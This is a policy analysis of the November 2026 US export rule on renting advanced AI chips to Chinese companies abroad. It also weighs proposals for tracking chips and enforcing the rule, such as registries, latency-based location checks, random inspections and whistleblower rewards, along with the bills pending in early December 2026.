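Chinese companies rent an estimated 1 million H100e abroad, and renting does not transfer any chips to them. BIS therefore regulates the supply of chips to the data centre, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

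The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The three best-documented Chinese rentals are all well above it. The servers a Chinese developer rented in Malaysia come to about three times the threshold, if they contained H100s. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia come to about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to about 45 times. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

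BIS wrote several provisions to stop companies from getting around the threshold:

- **Splitting capacity between sites.** BIS adds together data centres that share work or data as a single system, even if only a digital connection links them. A Chinese company could probably still stay below the threshold by running separate jobs with unconnected operators.
- **Using a middleman.** The rule also applies if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The chip seller may therefore need to know about its customer's customer's customer.
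- **Changing tenants later.** If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if it did not import the chips.
- **Using a supplier that BIS has doubts about.** BIS can notify a company individually that it needs a licence for a particular buyer or destination. This lets BIS act on intelligence without publishing it.

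Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule does not cover rentals from data centres inside the United States.

An exemption covers recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in an app. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. BIS would also need to verify how the chips are used, because chips that rank videos during the day could train a language model at night.

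### What if the data centre will not name its customers?

The seller is expected to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks and to be able to give them to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies in China or the other restricted places directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Law firms describe the consequence of missing information in two ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says sellers are presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre will not provide the information, and Holland & Knight agree. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe missing information as a warning sign that the seller has to resolve.

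The rule's wording, quoted by National Law Review, supports both descriptions. If a data centre does not provide enough information, that is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before going ahead. Missing information is therefore a warning sign, and it counts as knowledge if left unresolved. A seller could still rebut the presumption with other good evidence, such as independent confirmation that all the tenants are Malaysian banks. Without such evidence, the seller needs a licence.

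This removes much of the advantage of not asking questions, because missing information about tenants is now itself a red flag. But if the data centre gives the seller a convincing but false list of customers, the seller may not have knowledge, and BIS knows little more about who is using the chips than it did before.

### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a heightened risk of diversion, and it may add more countries. Holland & Knight says sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless everyone involved is on BIS's list of approved companies.

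A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need a licence in the five countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports on the products. BIS has in effect accepted these reports in place of licences. It should learn from them about sales that would not appear in US export filings, such as those from Taiwan to an American company's data centre in Malaysia. The exemption treats American companies as less risky, although two of those charged in the Supermicro case worked for one. It doesn't apply to the rule on Chinese tenants, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to count how much computing power it rents to them.

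### Does BIS have the authority?

US export control law lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, but a Chinese engineer can use a server in Malaysia without the server moving. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that such services fall outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed. WilmerHale point out that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law.

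The government's position is strongest when a company sells new chips. BIS has long restricted exports because of what the buyer will do with the items, and renting chips to a Chinese company can be seen as one such use. The government's position is weaker for chips that data centres already own, because BIS has to argue that a change of tenant is a "transfer" even though the owner and the location stay the same. WilmerHale also found that the rule does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

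BIS's most contentious claim is that its 2023 licence requirement for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China always covered data centres used mainly by a Chinese company. It says companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review argues that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such rentals. A company that reports itself may get a smaller penalty, but it would be admitting to a violation that a court might later find never took place.

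### Cost, choice of countries and enforcement

The government's main reason for the November rule is to stop companies from avoiding restrictions on buying chips by renting them in a third country, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for advanced AI.) In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

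The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, foundries, exporters and cloud companies. Katten, another law firm, advises even companies that finance data centres to check their exposure. A broad rule also affects harmless businesses, such as a small data-centre operator with no Chinese tenants that still has to document who owns its customers. The US government says it wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology, but every extra check makes American chips less convenient to buy. For now this probably does little to help Huawei abroad, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

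**Choice of countries.** There is good reason to include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which were often among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review, and appear repeatedly in smuggling investigations. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, because the best-known diversion cases run through South-East Asia, but BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that it cannot publish. India is not one of the five, although C4ADS found restricted chips passing through it. Smugglers can also use the list to see where they don't need a licence, so BIS will probably have to keep adding countries.

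BIS now has to process licences for five more countries, review applications from data centres around the world and read the monthly reports. It has few inspectors abroad, and its licence reviews already average two months. The delay in approving chip designers shows how a rule can require more vetting than staff can keep up with. Exempting US-headquartered recipients should reduce applications, and the bigger budget BIS has requested would help if Congress approves it.

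BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale thinks this suggests that government officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may have had doubts about issuing it.

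## What further information could regulators collect, and what would it reveal?

The November 2026 rule makes sellers find out more about their customers, but BIS still gets most of its information from the companies it regulates. Researchers, members of Congress and campaigners have proposed several ways to collect the missing information, and each would reveal something different.

| Proposal | What BIS would learn | Who would hold the data | What it would still miss |
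|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners | Who last declared owning each chip | BIS | Undeclared sales, remote users |
| Routine access to sales records | Who first bought each chip or server | Sellers and BIS | Later resale |
| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | The chip company or its customers | Chips that are switched off, remote users |
| Random inspections | What share of sites have missing chips | BIS or private auditors | Convincing fakes, chips moved after the visit |
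| Shared customs data | Whether a shipment moved on to another country | Customs services | Mislabelled goods, sales within a country |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | How a particular scheme works and who runs it | BIS | Schemes that no insider reports |

### Ownership and sales records

Grunewald and Aird (2023) proposed a chip registry in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the think tank IAPS. Sellers would report exports of advanced AI chips and of computers containing them, and BIS would keep a central list of the current owners outside the United States. When they proposed this, Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers were bringing only hundreds of controlled chips a year into China. CNAS argues that BIS could require notice of exports, reexports and changes of ownership without a new law.

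A smuggler would not report a sale to Shanghai, so the registry would still show the chip in Malaysia. But if someone found the chip in Shanghai, as happened with Gigabyte's rack, officials could look up its last declared owner and ask that company to account for its other chips. The registry would also give BIS a list of sites to inspect.

Routine access to sales records would be easier to start, because companies already keep them. Monthly reports already have to cover some American-owned sites, but otherwise BIS often has to ask for records, and what it receives can be incomplete. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. Server makers may have sold some of those chips, so BIS would need their records too, preferably with serial numbers it could match.

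These records contain trade secrets. A competitor could use them to see how fast a cloud company is expanding, and foreign spies would want a central list of the world's AI chips. The law already limits what BIS can publish about licences, but that would not protect the records from hackers. Sellers also worry about losing business. In talks about H200 sales to China in January 2026, Nvidia's general counsel called a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipment a deal-killer, according to Freedom Bunker. The company also wanted to raise the order size that triggers buyer vetting from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands.

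### Location verification

Most proposals for tracking chips don't use GPS, because smugglers can fake its signals and they often cannot get through data centre walls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Trusted "landmark" servers at known locations contact the chip, which sends back a reply that proves its identity cryptographically. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

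maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so network problems would mainly cause false alarms about honest buyers. To fool the system, a smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and use it in a machine close to the landmark.

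IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But it can only locate chips that reply, and a chip that doesn't reply might be broken, in storage or in a smuggler's warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests using delay checks first and following up odd results with a video tour or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage it or generate it with AI.

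In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

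There is better evidence that the basic method works. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that it said could show which country a chip was in. It is still unclear whether tracking would work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that nobody has tested location technology at that scale.

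Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "kill switches" and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill's text explicitly does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. That answers the objection about disabling chips, but any software that reports on a data centre still gives hackers another target. Nvidia has tried to limit this risk in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which customers install themselves. The software's code is open to inspection and it cannot disable a chip, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

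Foster's next proposal would revive the dispute. He wants to require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory only for some AI cloud companies outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 chips would supply only about 1% of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a timetable or said what will happen to companies that refuse, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

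A front company could install the location-reporting software on the servers it keeps and send the others to China. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips reporting their location with the chips the front company had bought. Location checks would therefore be much more useful alongside a registry or complete sales records. Location checks also would not show who was renting the chips.

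Industry executives say compulsory chip tracking would discourage export deals and hand markets to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. China's government has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips over security concerns, and other governments may not want American software reporting on their data centres either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that verification would allow the United States to export more chips, because it could be more confident about where they went. This is convincing for buyers in countries where BIS would otherwise require or refuse a licence, but it offers little to buyers in countries where no licence is needed.

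### Random inspections

BIS has asked Congress for money to increase its overseas enforcement staff from 25 to 65. More staff could do more checks, but BIS would learn how common diversion is only if it chose some of the sites at random. The chance that random checks find at least one site with missing chips is:

1 − (1 − share of sites with missing chips)^(number of checks)

If 5% of sites have missing chips, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites. The chance that all 60 find nothing wrong is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%.

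| Sites with missing chips | Chance that 60 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 99.8% |

Sixty checks are only about 3% of the number BIS completed in fiscal 2025. But the calculation assumes that officers always notice missing chips. If replicas or false records fooled them half the time, the chance of finding a problem in the 5% case would fall to 78%.

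Measuring the rate of diversion takes more checks than showing that it exists. If 60 checks found three sites with missing chips, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Finding 30 such sites in 600 checks would narrow the range to about 3% to 7%. These percentages are shares of sites, not of chips. One large data centre could be missing more chips than a hundred small ones have in total, so inspectors would need to record how many were missing at each site and allow for its size.

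Targeted checks cannot give an overall diversion rate unless BIS checks every site. Suppose officers visit the 100 most suspicious-looking of 1,000 sites and find chips missing at 20. If no chips are missing at the other 900, the overall rate is 2%. If chips are missing at 10% of them, it is 11%. The visits can't show which rate is right, because officers chose those 100 sites for looking more suspicious than the rest. The share of visits that find a problem might also rise from one year to the next because officers got better at choosing sites, even if smuggling had fallen.

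Targeted checks are the better way to catch smugglers, so BIS could keep most of its checks targeted and choose a small number at random. To choose sites at random, it needs a fairly complete list of them, which a registry could provide, and permission to enter. If 10 of 60 randomly chosen sites refused a visit, the other 50 might not be typical, because a site with missing chips has more reason to refuse.

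Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors approved by BIS, so that BIS does not have to do every inspection itself. About 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The visits would cost about $3,000 each, or about $2.5 million a year, which is 0.005% of what the chips cost.

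This estimate assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often, so chips spread across many small sites would be less likely to be found. Auditors would also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they inspect would pay them. BIS could penalise an auditor that did not follow its approved plan, but it would need to repeat some inspections to detect this. Data centres would have to let in outside auditors, who might see who the tenants were.

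### Shared customs data

If Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore shared individual shipment records with BIS, officials could trace a server from Taiwan to Malaysia and onward. They could also identify the companies behind gaps like the $3.2 billion difference between Chinese and Malaysian server records. A proposal carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) would create regional units in which BIS experts work with customs officers on loan from each country.

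According to trade records cited by Freedom Bunker, Megaspeed received at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in Malaysia in November 2025. Nvidia says it had stopped supplying the company five months earlier. If BIS had received the import records as the goods arrived, it could have asked immediately who was supplying them.

The shared records would need serial numbers or export-control classifications, because customs codes do not identify AI chips. Even with these, the records would miss a server labelled "electric components" or one resold within Malaysia.

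Customs records contain prices and customers' names, and a government may not want to give another country that information about its own companies. Trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia also depend on businesses trusting them. Governments may find it easier to share records of suspicious shipments than to open their whole databases, but BIS would still have to work out which shipments to ask about.

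### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee or business partner may know about a false customer list or a warehouse of replicas that would fool an inspector. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for this information. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, someone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the penalties. Whistleblowers in any country could report anonymously and would be legally protected from retaliation. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, begin a formal investigation.

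The model for rewarding informants is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has received tips from more than 130 countries. Insiders have already given tips about chips without being promised a reward. In March 2025 Singapore's authorities arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

The incentive to report is weakest when the offender is a small reseller in South-East Asia, and such resellers appear in many smuggling cases. BIS may be unable to collect a penalty from a company with no American business or with little money, and the whistleblower would then get nothing. The programme also could not measure diversion, because the number of reports would depend on who knew about the rewards and who expected to be paid.

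Businesses have objected to similar programmes, arguing that employees may exaggerate or report to the government before telling their employer. IAPS replies that the SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. The SEC also rewards people who report internally first, even if the company then reports itself, and in fiscal 2021 three-quarters of whistleblowers had tried internal channels first. A whistleblower's report may still contain confidential information about innocent customers, so BIS would need to limit who could read it.

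### Do higher penalties lead to more disclosure?

Higher penalties can encourage companies to report their own violations or to hide them, depending on how much a company saves by coming forward. If it cared only about penalties, a company that had found a violation would disclose it when:

penalty after disclosure < chance of being caught × penalty without disclosure

Suppose a company has made $10 million of unlawful sales. It would pay $20 million if BIS caught it, at Applied Materials' rate of twice the value of the sales, or $5 million if it reported itself, at roughly Exyte's rate of half the value. Disclosure is cheaper on average if the company thinks its chance of being caught is above 25%. Doubling both penalties wouldn't change that threshold, but doubling only the penalty for companies that stay silent would lower it to 12.5%, so more companies would probably disclose.

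This leaves out the risk of prosecution and the damage to the company's reputation, and it assumes the company has already found the violation. If penalties are high even after disclosure, managers may decide not to search old records, because they would then know about any problem they found. The safest way to increase disclosure is therefore to raise penalties for concealment while keeping a large, predictable discount for companies that report themselves.

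Whistleblower rewards would also help, because they make violators more likely to be caught. An employee could receive between $2 million and $6 million from a $20 million penalty, so the company would have a reason to report the violation first. The evidence on such rewards comes mostly from finance. IAPS cites research suggesting that the SEC programme reduced financial reporting fraud and led companies to strengthen compliance, but calls the results tentative. BIS's penalties are hard to learn from because a few large cases dominate the totals. Since fiscal 2011 the yearly total has ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million.

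### The bills in early December 2026

None of the three main bills on collecting information or regulating remote access was law by 5 December 2026.

The Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and he was the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

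The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor inventories of them. How much BIS learned would depend on which methods it accepted. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, allowed on-site audits, checks through landmark servers or, in some cases, regular certificates from American-headquartered companies. Certificates would cost those companies the least, but BIS would again be relying on the companies' own statements. Companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion.

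The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act earlier in 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. There is no sign that the House has voted on it, and it is not among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as part of the defence package.

The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not. The bill would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, and BIS could then require operators to report their tenants as a condition of a licence. Nvidia had warned customers that the bill could expose them to legal action, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026), citing CNBC. On 30 November the company said it supported legislation to give the remote-access rules explicit authority. The defence package does not include this bill by name, but it does include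 the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.
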